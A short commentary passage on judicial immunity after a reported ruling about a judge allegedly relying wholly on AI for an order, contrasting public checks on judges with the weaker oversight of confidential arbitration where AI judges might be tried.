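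Judges are responsible for their decisions, but the losing party can rarely sue them. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports a ruling that a judge was immune from a lawsuit over an order that allegedly came entirely from AI. American judges have long had this immunity for their judicial acts, however badly they perform them. Higher courts can still reverse their decisions, newspapers can criticise them, and voters or disciplinary bodies can sometimes remove judges from office. All of these checks require the decision and its reasons to be public.

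Arbitration has much weaker versions of these checks, because the proceedings are usually confidential and courts seldom review the reasoning. A bad decision is therefore least likely to come to light in private disputes over documents, even though the low stakes and the parties' consent make these disputes seem a safe place to try out an AI judge.
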